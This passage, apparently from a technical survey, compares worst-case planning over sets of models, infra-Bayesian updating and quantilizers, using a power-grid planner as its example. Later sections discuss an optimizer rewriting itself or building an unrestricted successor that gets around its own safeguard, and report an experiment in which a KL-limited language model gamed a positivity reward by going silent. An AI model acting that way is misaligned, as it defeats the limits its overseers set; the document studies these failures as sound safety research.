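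Both versions depend on numbers that someone has to estimate. Even if operators always detected an uncovered plan the first time they ran it, they would need about eight years of daily schedules to be 95 per cent confident that η is at most 0.001. If a schedule that risks overvoltage causes trouble on only one day in ten, they would need ten times as long.

If the estimate of η is too low, the protection weakens in proportion. With q = 0.05 and a true η of 0.005, the chance of running an uncovered plan could rise from 2 per cent to as much as 10 per cent. With a maximin planner, a single uncovered plan can turn complete safety into certain failure.

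Past frequencies are unreliable if the grid itself changes. Suppose new solar farms make voltage harder to control, so that on one sunny afternoon every familiar schedule becomes uncovered. On that afternoon η is 1, and sampling more widely among the same schedules gives no protection, because soft selection protects against errors in a small share of plans and this error affects them all.

Discarding the plans that look best removes the uncovered plans only if they rank at the top. In the example they do, so discarding the top 100 would remove every uncovered plan and nothing else. If their lower expectations were £9.9 million, about 2,000 covered plans would rank above them, and discarding the top 100 would remove only sound plans. The planner can't work out where the uncovered plans rank from a limit on η alone.

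### Can the set of models absorb soft selection?

A defender of maximin can reply that the limit on uncovered plans is a belief about the world, so it belongs in the set. Suppose the planner adds the belief that at most 0.1 per cent of the base distribution is uncovered and that no lower expectation is more than £32 million too high, so that the set includes every way of distributing those errors among the plans. A maximin planner that can randomize then samples from about the top 11 per cent and guarantees £9.46 million. By the reasoning behind the ball theorem, no other rule guarantees more.

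The planner's beliefs now determine q, so it softens its choice without a separate rule. This also works if the planner gives the new belief only some weight. Suppose it assigns 90 per cent probability to the hypothesis that all the lower expectations are correct, and 10 per cent to the hypothesis about uncovered plans. It then samples from about the top 2.2 per cent, and if the second hypothesis is true, it has a just under 5 per cent chance of running an uncovered plan. Unlike "anything could happen", this hypothesis affects the choice, because it makes concentrating on a few plans worse than spreading over many.

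The modeller has to write the belief in this coupled form, because a separate error limit of £32 million for each plan would leave the ranking unchanged, and maximin would select an uncovered plan.

Sets of models can therefore absorb soft selection mathematically, but this moves the assumption into the set without removing it. The enlarged set includes the base distribution, η and H, which the combined rule also needed. The planner cannot get η from the models of weather and demand, because η measures how often those models fail. If the true η is 0.005, the truth lies outside the enlarged set too, and the guarantee of £9.46 million may be false. The planner could add a belief about how far η might be wrong, but that belief would also need a limit. At some point, a developer has to rely on evidence about the base distribution or on an assumption.

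A reader of *infrafunctions and robust optimization*, the post in which Appel presented the ball theorem, similarly objected that the assumption of a small average error hides most of the difficulty. A simple, broad distribution over plans does not clearly separate plans that build another powerful optimizer from plans that don't. Plans that build one could then dominate the top of the ranking, which would make sampling from the top unsafe.

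The reader suggested drawing simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and plans, and lowering the guarantee for any plan that crosses them. Developers might be able to draw these boundaries from relatively few examples. The planner could then select harder inside the boundaries than outside them, which a single value of q does not allow. This is a good reason to put the caution in the set of models. But the boundaries have to enclose the region where the models are reliable, and a boundary in the wrong place leaves plans inside it that the set does not cover. The reader also noted that a planner that scores whole histories has an incentive to stop people from causing unfamiliar situations. A grid planner, for example, might obstruct engineers who want to test new equipment.

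Another reader of the post was uneasy about relying on the single worst case and asked whether sampling from the worst 10 per cent of possibilities would serve the same purpose. Sampling this way would make the planner less sensitive to one extreme model, but it would require probabilities for the models. It would not add the missing voltage variable, so an uncovered schedule could still rank first.

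## Decisions made one after another

The guarantees described above apply to a single choice, but a grid planner makes a new choice every day and learns something between choices. Ideally it would be dynamically consistent, meaning that a plan it judged best in advance would still look best when the time came to carry it out. A planner with one probability distribution achieves this by applying Bayes' rule, but a planner with a credal set may not achieve it. Quantilizers have a different problem, which is that limits that look tight for each choice can be loose over a series of choices.

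### How updating can overturn a plan

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use an urn to show what goes wrong when an agent updates a credal set in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in it. The urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow. The agent believes that between 30 and 50 are red. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on black or red, and a correct bet wins $100. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins $100 anyway.

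Before the draw, the agent can plan to bet on red, which wins if the ball is red or yellow. There are exactly 80 such balls, so this plan is worth $66.67. A plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow. In the worst case, 50 balls are red and only 70 balls win, so this plan guarantees $58.33. Under maximin, the agent therefore plans to bet on red.

Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, and it updates each distribution. If 30 balls are red, 40 of the 70 non-yellow balls are black. If 50 are red, 40 of the 90 non-yellow balls are black. A bet on black now guarantees $44.44 and a bet on red only $42.86, so the agent drops its plan and bets on black. The plan was good because fewer red balls meant more yellow ones, but the updated set no longer reflects that compensation once yellow is ruled out.

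The switch can cost the agent money whatever the colour of the ball. Suppose the agent starts with a ticket that pays $100 for black or yellow. It would pay $5 to exchange this for a ticket on red or yellow, which guarantees $8.33 more. If the ball is yellow, both tickets pay the same and the agent has lost $5. If it is not yellow, the agent will pay another $1 to change back, ending up with its original ticket and $6 less.

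An agent that foresees its change of mind can avoid this trap. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, analyses "consistent planning", in which an agent takes its own later choices as given and plans around them. In the urn example, such an agent knows it will end up betting on black, so it values the situation at $58.33. It would pay up to $8.33 not to be told whether the ball is yellow, because without that information it could stick to red.

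Another solution is to enlarge the credal set so that each stage has its own worst case, one for whether the ball is yellow and one for its colour if it isn't. This is the sequential version of an action-by-action set. The agent then plans from the start to bet on black and keeps to that plan. But it achieves this consistency by ignoring its knowledge that exactly a third of the balls are black, since the enlarged set allows the chance of black to be anything from 26 to 43 per cent.

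### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses a sequence of bets to argue that a perfectly rational agent never has imprecise probabilities. In his example, an agent cares only about money and puts the chance of rain between 10 and 80 per cent. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B, offered immediately afterwards, wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The agent knows in advance that it will be offered both bets, and it learns nothing new between the offers.

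Anyone who accepts both bets is certain to gain $5. But the lowest expected value is −$5 for bet A and −$7.50 for bet B, so a maximin agent that considers each bet alone rejects both. Missing a certain gain is less bad than the certain loss in the urn example, but Elga finds it absurd that a rational agent could reject both bets.

A maximin agent that looks ahead accepts both bets and gets the $5. If it has accepted bet A, adding bet B raises its guaranteed total from −$5 to $5, so it will accept B. It can foresee this, so it accepts A.

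Elga also objects to agents that rely on plans. Suppose Sally rejects bet A and then considers bet B, which she had planned to accept. In a second case, bet B is the only offer she ever gets. Her beliefs about rain and the money at stake are the same in both cases. According to Elga, rationality therefore can't require her to accept B in the first case and leave her free to reject it in the second.

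This objection doesn't affect the maximin agent that looks ahead, because if it had rejected A by mistake, it would treat B the same way in both cases. The objection does apply to the urn. If yellow pays $100, the best plan is to bet on red. If yellow pays nothing, the best plan is to bet on black, which guarantees $33.33, while red guarantees only $25. So an agent that keeps to its plans will choose between black and red according to what a yellow ball would have paid, even after it learns that the ball isn't yellow.

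*Ambiguity and awareness* describes a dilemma for any agent whose beliefs are not given by a single probability distribution. The agent must give up dynamic consistency, restrict its preferences, or give up "consequentialism", the principle that only what can still happen should affect a choice. Infra-Bayesianism gives up consequentialism.

### Keeping a record of the other branches

In an infra-Bayesian agent's set, each element has two parts. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write it as (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale and b is an offset. The element assigns a payoff function f the value

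λ E_μ[f] + b,

and the agent scores f by the lowest value that any element gives it. At the start λ is 1 and b is 0, so this is the familiar lower expectation.

Suppose the agent observes an event L, and let g be the payoff of each history under its plan. The update is

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

The first part keeps only the histories in which L happened, without rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. An element that gave the observation a low probability therefore carries less weight afterwards. The second part adds to the offset whatever the plan would have earned, on average, in the histories that the observation eliminated. Finally, the agent shifts and rescales the values of the whole set so that a constant payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1. This doesn't change the ranking of actions.

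In the urn example, let r be the chance of red. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, each element keeps a weight of 1/3 on black and r on red, and its offset is $100 × (2/3 − r), the expected payoff from yellow. A bet on red scores 100r + 100(2/3 − r), which is $66.67 for every r. A bet on black scores 100 − 100r, which is $58.33 at worst. Both bets have the same values as before the draw, so the agent keeps to its plan. If the set contains only one distribution, the offset is the same for every action and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

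An example from Diffractor and Vanessa shows a drawback of this repair. An agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In the first possible environment, it earns 1 for naming the side the coin landed on and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

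Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of one half, so updating them separately leaves the agent indifferent, since either answer could earn nothing. The offsets break the tie, but they depend on what the agent would have said if the coin had landed tails:

| Answer the agent would give on tails | Offset, first environment | Offset, second environment | Guarantee from "heads" now | Guarantee from "tails" now |
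|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| "Heads" | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent that would have answered correctly on tails has already secured a good result in the first environment, so it now focuses on the second and says "tails". An agent that would have answered wrongly on tails has to focus on the first and says "heads". The two agents have the same evidence and options, but they should answer differently now because they would have answered differently on tails.

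Hanany and Klibanoff prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. They add a third option to the urn that pays about $52.78 for either black or red. The best plans stay the same. But the agent will keep betting on black when yellow pays nothing only if its updated chance of black is at least 52.8 per cent, and will keep betting on red when yellow pays $100 only if that chance is at most 47.2 per cent. No single updated credal set satisfies both conditions. Their solution applies Bayes' rule to only part of the credal set, chosen according to the earlier choice and the options available. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to graded sets, including Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences.

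The idea has a precedent in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993), which defines Bayesian update rules for beliefs that are not ordinary probabilities, and a maximum-likelihood rule for sets of distributions. Under the latter, the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to them. Kosoy has credited the 1993 paper with the correct update rule, whereas Hanany and Klibanoff list the maximum-likelihood rule among those that lead agents to abandon their earlier plans.

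In the urn example, "not yellow" is most likely if 50 balls are red, so the maximum-likelihood rule values a bet on red at $55.56 and a bet on black at $44.44. The infra-Bayesian update gives the same values, after rescaling, if yellow pays $100. But if yellow pays nothing, the maximum-likelihood rule still favours red, although the best plan was to bet on black. The two can disagree because the maximum-likelihood rule always treats the eliminated branch as if it would have paid the maximum, while the infra-Bayesian update uses what that branch would actually have paid.

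A grid planner's choice on a calm Wednesday may depend on what it would have done in a storm that never came. The planner therefore has to keep a record of its plans for the storm, or of their values, and an auditor who sees only Wednesday's forecast and schedules can't check whether the choice was right.

### Quantilizing steps and quantilizing policies

A quantilizer can select one step at a time or a whole policy, which is a rule that sets every step in advance, including the response to each possible observation. A single selection raises a plan's probability by a factor of at most 1/q. If the quantilizer selects each of n steps separately, these factors multiply, so the probability of the whole sequence can rise by a factor of up to (1/q)ⁿ, or a million when q = 0.1 and n = 6.

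Suppose six gas plants hold the grid's voltage steady. On any given day there is a 1 in 10 chance that the operators shut one down, and they restart none that week. The chance that they shut down all six in six days is about 1 in a million. If each shutdown saves money and ranks in the top tenth of that day's options, a planner that quantilizes day by day with q = 0.1 will always shut down all six. If it quantilizes six-day plans instead, the chance is at most 1 in 100,000.

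The tighter limit costs some performance. Suppose the estimated saving from each day's schedule is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of £1 million:

| Rule | Largest factor for a six-day sequence | Average estimated gain over imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 per cent of each day's schedules | 1,000,000 | £10.5 million |
| Top 68 per cent of each day's schedules | 10 | £3.1 million |
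| Top 10 per cent of six-day plans | 10 | £4.3 million |

For the same limit, selecting whole plans gains more than selecting day by day. The difference is much greater over a full year. To hold the overall factor to 10, a planner that selected day by day would have to keep the top 99.4 per cent of each day's schedules, which is barely different from imitation.

The factors matter only when harm depends on a combination of steps. If each day's harm depends only on that day's schedule, and schedules do not affect later days, then expected harm is at most 10 times the operators', both each day and in total. Taylor considered this case when she proposed quantilizers. This case includes a schedule that might overload a line for an afternoon, but not a series of shutdowns.

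A planner that selects whole policies also has to stick to its selection. It can draw one policy at the start and follow it, or draw each action from the selected policies that match its actions so far, which gives the same probabilities. But if it re-ranks the remaining plans every day and draws from the new top tenth, the daily factors of ten multiply again.

Kosoy extended quantilization to Markov decision processes, in which a system moves at random between a finite number of states, with odds that depend on the current state and action. The planner knows these odds but not a hidden penalty attached to the states. It knows only that the penalty averages at most η under a trusted reference policy. The guaranteed value of a policy is then

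average reward − ηM.

To find M, the planner divides the share of time its policy spends in each state by the share the reference policy spends there, giving less weight to later times, and takes the largest ratio. If operators run the grid with thin reserves 5 per cent of the time and the planner's policy does so 20 per cent of the time, M is at least 4.

Because M compares time spent in states, six unusual choices result in a penalty of a million only if they lead to a state that the reference policy visits that rarely. The states must therefore record whatever makes a situation dangerous. The planner will treat a grid with no gas plants running as very risky if the states include the number running, but it may treat that grid as normal if they include only demand and generation.

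Kosoy proved that, with steady discounting of the future, some best policy depends only on the current state, although it may have to randomize. In *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy (2018) showed that an algorithm can find such a policy exactly, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The method guards against a hidden penalty but assumes that the planner has the correct probabilities of moving between states, so a planner who doubts those probabilities would need further protection.

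### Would the agent remove its own randomness?

A quantilizer with an ordinary utility function has a reason to rewrite itself as a maximizer. In the earlier example of four kinds of schedule, its choices had an average estimate of £11.8 million, while the best schedule had an estimate of £14 million. By its own estimates, it could gain £2.2 million per choice by switching.

In *infrafunctions and robust optimization*, Appel argues that an agent with an infrafunction does not have this incentive, because a mixture can score higher than any of its parts. The agent still needs an update rule, since even the result of its own random draw is new information. In the earlier example, the two schedules are worth 10 each, with a possible loss of 4 in total between them, and choosing by coin toss guarantees 8. Once the coin has picked the first schedule, an agent that restarts its reasoning sees a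 guarantee of only 6 from running that schedule and 8 from tossing again, so it would keep tossing forever.

Appel's update works like the infra-Bayesian one, with utility functions in place of distributions. After a history h, each utility function V in the set becomes

P(h) × V(what follows h) + the part of V's expected value that comes from histories without h.

In the coin example, the second term is half the value of the second schedule, which the agent would have run if the coin had landed the other way. With this term included, running the first schedule still guarantees 8. Tossing again would raise the overall probability of the second schedule to three quarters and guarantee only 7, so the agent stops tossing.

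Appel proves that after any history, optimizing the updated infrafunction does at least as well, judged from the start, as optimizing any other utility function or infrafunction. The agent therefore gains nothing by changing its goals. As in the infra-Bayesian case, the update depends on what the agent does in other branches. If one utility function in the set already scores well in those branches, the agent can largely ignore it in the current branch and concentrate on the ones that score badly.

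The commenter who questioned the assumption of a small average error under the base distribution also argued that, if it holds, even an ordinary quantilizer is stable. Suppose the quantilizer selects a whole policy at the start. Some policies with high estimates might build another optimizer that has no limit on its selection and produces a terrible result. These policies must be rare under the base distribution, or the average error would not be small, so the quantilizer is unlikely to pick one even without an infrafunction.

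If the assumption is false, the top-ranked plans in a broad base distribution may all be plans to build an optimizer with no limit on how hard it searches. The quantilizer would then always pick one of these plans.

Appel and the commenter also mean different things by stability. Appel means that the agent has no incentive to replace its goals, while the commenter means that it almost never follows a plan that gets around its own safeguard, such as building a separate system that lacks it. Appel's theorem establishes only the first kind of stability. It takes the infrafunction as given, so if the infrafunction assigns too high a guarantee to building an unrestricted optimizer, an agent that keeps the infrafunction may still build one.

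Another reader suggested basing the distribution on what people do through a particular user interface. People aren't quantilizers, so their actions wouldn't include removing their own randomization, but they might include building a successor. The reader saw no reason for a quantilizer to prefer building another quantilizer over building an ordinary optimizer if the distribution gave both equal weight.

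The commenter does think infrafunctions could help. An infrafunction that scores whole histories can give a lower guarantee to building a dangerous optimizer because of what that optimizer would later do. To do this, it must treat a successor's actions like the agent's own, or lower the guarantee whenever the world enters an unfamiliar state. An agent that randomizes because of a maximin calculation would then also want its successors to randomize.

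Even a small share of such plans creates a serious risk over time. If 1 in 10,000 of the operators' daily plans would build an unrestricted optimizer, a quantilizer that draws a new plan each day with q = 0.1 could have a 0.1 per cent chance of building one on any given day, or about 31 per cent over a year. Selecting one policy for the whole year would not improve the guarantee, because the operators would have a 3.6 per cent chance of building one in a year and the bound is ten times that, or about 36 per cent. To lower the risk, a developer would have to recognise such plans and remove them from the base distribution.

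## What each method must learn and compute

A worst-case planner needs a credal set, and a soft optimizer needs a base distribution. Often neither exists in advance, so each has to learn what it needs from experience or from people. It then has to find a good plan before the decision is due.

### Learning against an adversary

A bandit problem, named after the slot machine, is a repeated choice among actions whose rewards a learner discovers only by trying them. In 2024 Kosoy introduced a version for credal sets, which later papers call robust bandits. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to every action, and the game runs as follows:

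1. Nature fixes one hypothesis from a known class without revealing it.
2. The learner picks an action.
3. An adversary picks any distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to that action.
4. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and collects the reward.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat for T rounds. The adversary can pick a different distribution each round, based on everything the learner has done so far. On the grid, the adversary represents whatever the hypothesis leaves open, such as the weather.

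Let V* be the highest lower expectation that any action has under the true hypothesis. The learner's regret is

T × V* − expected total reward.

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

The usual standard for adversarial problems is stricter because it compares the learner with the single action that would have earned the most in hindsight. Suppose that, under the true hypothesis, the full schedule saves £3 million a day and the lean one saves anything from −£2 million to £7 million, so the best guarantee is £3 million. If a mild summer lets the lean schedule save £7 million every day, a learner that always runs the full schedule has no regret in Kosoy's sense, but its regret by the usual standard is £4 million a day.

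Specific hypotheses can recover part of that loss. In the mild summer, the hypothesis "the lean schedule saves at least £6 million on average" is also true. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that a learner with low regret under every hypothesis in its class must roughly match the best guarantee that any true hypothesis gives. If the class includes this one, the learner must save about £6 million on average.

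The stricter standard often cannot be met. With k unrelated actions, T choices and rewards between 0 and 1, the best possible regret in hindsight is of order √(kT). For a million schedules and a year of daily choices, √(kT) is about 19,000, far above the maximum possible loss of 365. Decisions with several steps can be harder still, and Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret against the best policy in hindsight grows exponentially with the number of steps.

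### Optimism about the hypothesis, pessimism within it

Suppose the learner has two hypotheses, which agree that the full schedule saves £3 million a day. Under hypothesis A, the lean schedule saves at least £6 million a day on average, and under hypothesis B it could lose £2 million. A planner that merged both hypotheses into one credal set would always run the full schedule. If A were true, the planner would save £3 million a day less than the lean schedule's guaranteed average, and it would never learn that A was true.

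Kosoy's algorithm instead acts on the hypothesis that offers the highest guarantee among those the data have not ruled out. Here that is A, so the algorithm runs the lean schedule. If the savings average £6 million or more, it has no regret, even if B is true and the adversary merely happens to choose favourable outcomes. If the average falls clearly below £6 million, it rejects A and returns to the full schedule. The trial might have cost £5 million a day, but the algorithm only has to run it once.

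Within each hypothesis, the learner still counts only on the lower expectation. It can use data to reject a hypothesis, but not to predict what the adversary will do next.

### How much data and computing time

The √T bound from Kosoy's traffic-light example holds, up to logarithmic factors, whenever each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. Regret grows only with the logarithm of T if, whenever an over-optimistic hypothesis makes a bad action look best, its predictions for that action differ from the true hypothesis's predictions by a clear margin.

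Inequalities are often much harder to learn. Kosoy constructs a family of problems whose hypotheses approach inequalities and in which regret must grow at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the number of dimensions. With 21 dimensions, that is T^0.9, so average regret can shrink only very slowly. This is awkward for safety because people naturally state safety properties as inequalities, such as "the chance of a blackout is at most one in 100,000".

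Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to decisions with several steps and reduced the regret bound there from order T^(2/3) to order √T. The bound also depends on the size of the problem. For a daily task with 24 steps, 10 possible states, 5 actions and a reward of at most 1 per day, it becomes useful only after about 2.9 million days, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Real learners may do far better than this worst-case bound.

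The estimation method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's predicted distribution whenever it lies outside that hypothesis's credal set. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The bettor for a true hypothesis would profit whenever the market's prediction was far from that hypothesis's set. Because no bettor's wealth can exceed the fixed total, the prediction can't stay far from the set for long.

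An extra bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. Suppose that, according to a true hypothesis, an action earns at least 0.7. The action actually earns 0.8, and the market predicts 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so only the extra bettor has a reason to correct it.

This market needs little data. With a million hypotheses, its total squared error over all rounds is at most about 19 with 99 per cent confidence, where the largest possible error in one round is 1. With a trillion hypotheses, the limit is about 33. But the algorithm updates every bettor in every round, so a trillion hypotheses take a million times as much computation as a million.

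Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a case in which computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of rounds. In this case, the possible actions and the possible average outcomes each form a ball, and the rewards and hypotheses are linear.

The first algorithm keeps a region of combinations of actions and average outcomes that it treats as possible. The region starts small, so the worst case within it looks better than the true worst case, which makes the learner optimistic. The learner runs the most promising action for a block of n rounds. If the average outcome falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it.

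The number of such surprises grows only with the logarithm of n, and each adds at most about n to the regret. Noise adds about √n in each of the other T/n blocks. Leaving out logarithms and constants, total regret is n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is near T^(2/3). For a million rounds, n is 10,000 and regret is about 20,000.

The second algorithm ends a block as soon as the evidence of a surprise is strong enough, which lowers the figure to about 1,000, or √T. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement when the researchers gave it their notes. No learner can improve the dependence on T by more than logarithmic factors.

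Small changes to this case make the problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. One is to replace the ball of average outcomes with a simplex, the shape that represents probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. Another is to let the actions form a polytope, a region with flat faces, as they do when each power station has a minimum and maximum output. A third is to allow hypotheses that multiply the action by the outcome. In all these cases, finding the best action is hard even for a planner that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which planning is easy but learning is hard.

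These results concern the hardest instances, so a grid planner might still find good schedules by approximate search. But it would lose the guarantee that no other schedule has a lower expectation that is much higher.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

An optimistic learner has to be able to recover from its trials. In a bandit problem every round starts afresh, and in Appel and Kosoy's longer tasks every episode begins from the same state. But if a trial schedule burns out a transformer, the next day's trial starts without it.

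*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent isn't told which is which. Without prior knowledge or help, no learning rule can guarantee a good result, because the agent can find out only by trying an action, and it can't undo the choice.

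In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) give the agent a mentor, which could be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent assigns probabilities to world models and updates them by Bayes' rule. It then selects models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95 per cent, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across them. It sometimes defers to the mentor, more often when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than the agent can guarantee. In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of deferring falls to zero.

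The safety proof applies to any event that has never happened, such as a voltage collapse, even if nobody has described it to the agent. One of the agent's models matches the true world until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Observations made before the event can't distinguish this model from the true world, so it stays in the set if β is high enough, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or lets the mentor decide.

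The chance that the agent ever causes the event by itself is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior probability of that pessimistic model. If w is 0.001, β must be at least 99.999 per cent to guarantee a chance of at most 1 per cent. The theorem applies to harmless novelties as well as disasters, so the agent would also leave many useful innovations to its mentor.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the agent's models (realizability). If it isn't, the pessimistic copy of it may be missing too, and the proof fails. Infra-Bayesianism addresses this problem by allowing hypotheses that describe only part of the world, but using credal sets does not by itself make irreversible mistakes avoidable. Both approaches use maximin but prove different things, so a grid planner that has incomplete models and can also destroy equipment needs both kinds of protection.

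With β close to 1, Cohen and Hutter's agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take. But a high β doesn't limit how often the agent takes actions that the mentor takes only rarely. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time, however high β is. A quantilizer based on the mentor's behaviour would rule out actions the mentor never takes and also cap the probability of each rare one.

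Agents that rely on mentors may have to ask for help very often. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, the rate of asking and the regret can both fall towards zero.

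The 2025 paper extends this positive result to agents that also pursue reward and may never see the same situation twice. It assumes the agent can recognise similar situations and apply what it has learned in one to another. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bound weakens quickly as situations become more complex. When 10 numbers describe a situation, regret over T steps can grow as T^(21/22), which is about 534,000 for a million steps, ignoring constants. They also describe a 2019 result by Kosoy for a finite number of situations and hypotheses. In that setting, the agent can approach the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

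### Samples for a soft optimizer

Taylor's bound holds from a quantilizer's first choice, so the planner never has to try a dangerous schedule to learn which hypothesis is true. The quantilizer does need enough samples and a trustworthy base distribution.

On average, it takes 1/q draws to find a plan in the top fraction q. With q = 0.01 that is 100 draws, or about 460 for a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. Estimating where the cut-off lies takes more draws. If the planner draws 10,000 plans, about 100 will be in the top hundredth. A q of one in a billion would need a billion draws, which would take a single processor about 32 years at one second each. Training a policy with a KL penalty avoids most of this computation at the time of choice by doing the work in advance.

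A planner that combines the two methods has to evaluate each sampled plan under every model, so 20 models and 100 sampled plans require 2,000 simulations. This is still far easier than some of the planning problems that Kosoy and Pathak prove hard. In their hard cases with linear rewards, computing the guaranteed value of a given action is a routine convex optimization, and only the search for the best action is hard. Ranking a sample avoids that search, but the planner has to accept a plan from the top fraction instead of the best one.

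### Learning the base distribution

Operators' past schedules are a limited list, so a developer would usually train a model to imitate the operators and sample from that. Any error in the imitation then enters the bound. If the operators choose faulty plans with probability η, and the imitator's distribution differs from theirs by at most δ in total variation, a quantilizer's chance of running a faulty plan is at most

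(η + δ)/q.

With η = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, as in the earlier example, an imitation error δ of 0.002 raises the limit on the chance of a faulty plan from 1 per cent to 21 per cent. The imitation error therefore has to be much smaller than q, which is hard to achieve for long plans. A daily error of 0.0001 can add up to 0.0365 over a year, which by itself allows a 36 per cent chance of a faulty plan when q is 0.1.

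A KL limit can fail more badly. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that staying close to an imitator need not keep an agent close to the people the imitator learned from. Suppose the operators never disable an alarm, but the imitator assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to disabling it. The imitator still fits the operators' behaviour very well. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite KL divergence from the operators, because it sometimes disables the alarm.

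Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable pattern of behaviour and favours simple ones. For any pattern that fits the operators' record, there is another that matches it until some new event occurs and then switches to maximizing reward. The second pattern also fits the record, so the imitator must give it some probability. As a result, a reward-maximizing agent constrained to stay close to the imitator can do as it likes after such an event. A similar construction makes unprecedented events look dangerous to Cohen and Hutter's agent.

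Suppose a program needs 20 extra bits to describe the switch. The imitator then gives the second pattern about a millionth of the weight of the first. An agent that adopts the second pattern adds roughly 14 nats to its KL divergence from the imitator once, and almost nothing after that. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

A quantilizer that draws whole policies is less exposed to this problem, because its cap applies to every policy. If the imitator gives such policies a total probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 draws one with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

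Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher, rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive, and limited its total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 per conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student received a middling reward. Most of the KL divergence came early, when the agent first went silent, and staying silent added little more.

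A divergence of 10 roughly corresponds to behaviour that the original model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly meet a student's remarks with silence. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model above the agent with the limit of 20 in 89 per cent of cases. The experiment supports the claim that agents exploit simple behaviour that an imitator has failed to rule out. It does not test the theorem's prediction about new events, and the harm was slight.

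### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is itself a form of worst-case reasoning. It uses the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model of the operators gives three schedules probabilities of 70, 30 and 0 per cent, and another gives them 50, 40 and 10. The imitator uses 50, 30 and 0, and asks a person for help the remaining 20 per cent of the time.

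If the true demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never overstates the probability of an action, so any agent within a KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the demonstrator. The same reasoning restores the quantilizer's bound. If the planner caps each plan's probability at the imitator's probability divided by q, that probability can't exceed the operators' probability for the plan divided by q. When the models agree on less than a fraction q of the total probability, the caps add up to less than 1, and the planner has to ask for help.

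This again assumes realizability, but for models of people instead of models of the world. It also requires someone to be available. The probability of asking falls to zero over time, but the theorem would still allow it to be 1/√t on day t, which adds up to about 200 requests on average in the first 10,000 days.

The exact imitator requires too much computation, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation that they trust. Several separately trained imitators might serve as the set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the imitators cover every relevant way the demonstrator might behave.

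## Experiments that compare caution about models with limits on selection

The first infra-Bayesian learning agent appeared in 2026, but its developers did not test it against a quantilizer or any other soft optimizer. The closest comparisons come from two related fields. Developers of language models can distrust a learned score or limit how far training moves a model to raise that score. Researchers who train controllers on recorded data can plan pessimistically with learned world models or keep the controller close to the recorded behaviour.

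The results depend heavily on whether at least one model in the set assigns a suitably low value to a bad plan. If one does, the worst-case evaluation uses that low value. Otherwise, every model assigns the plan too high a value.

### An agent that acts on ranges

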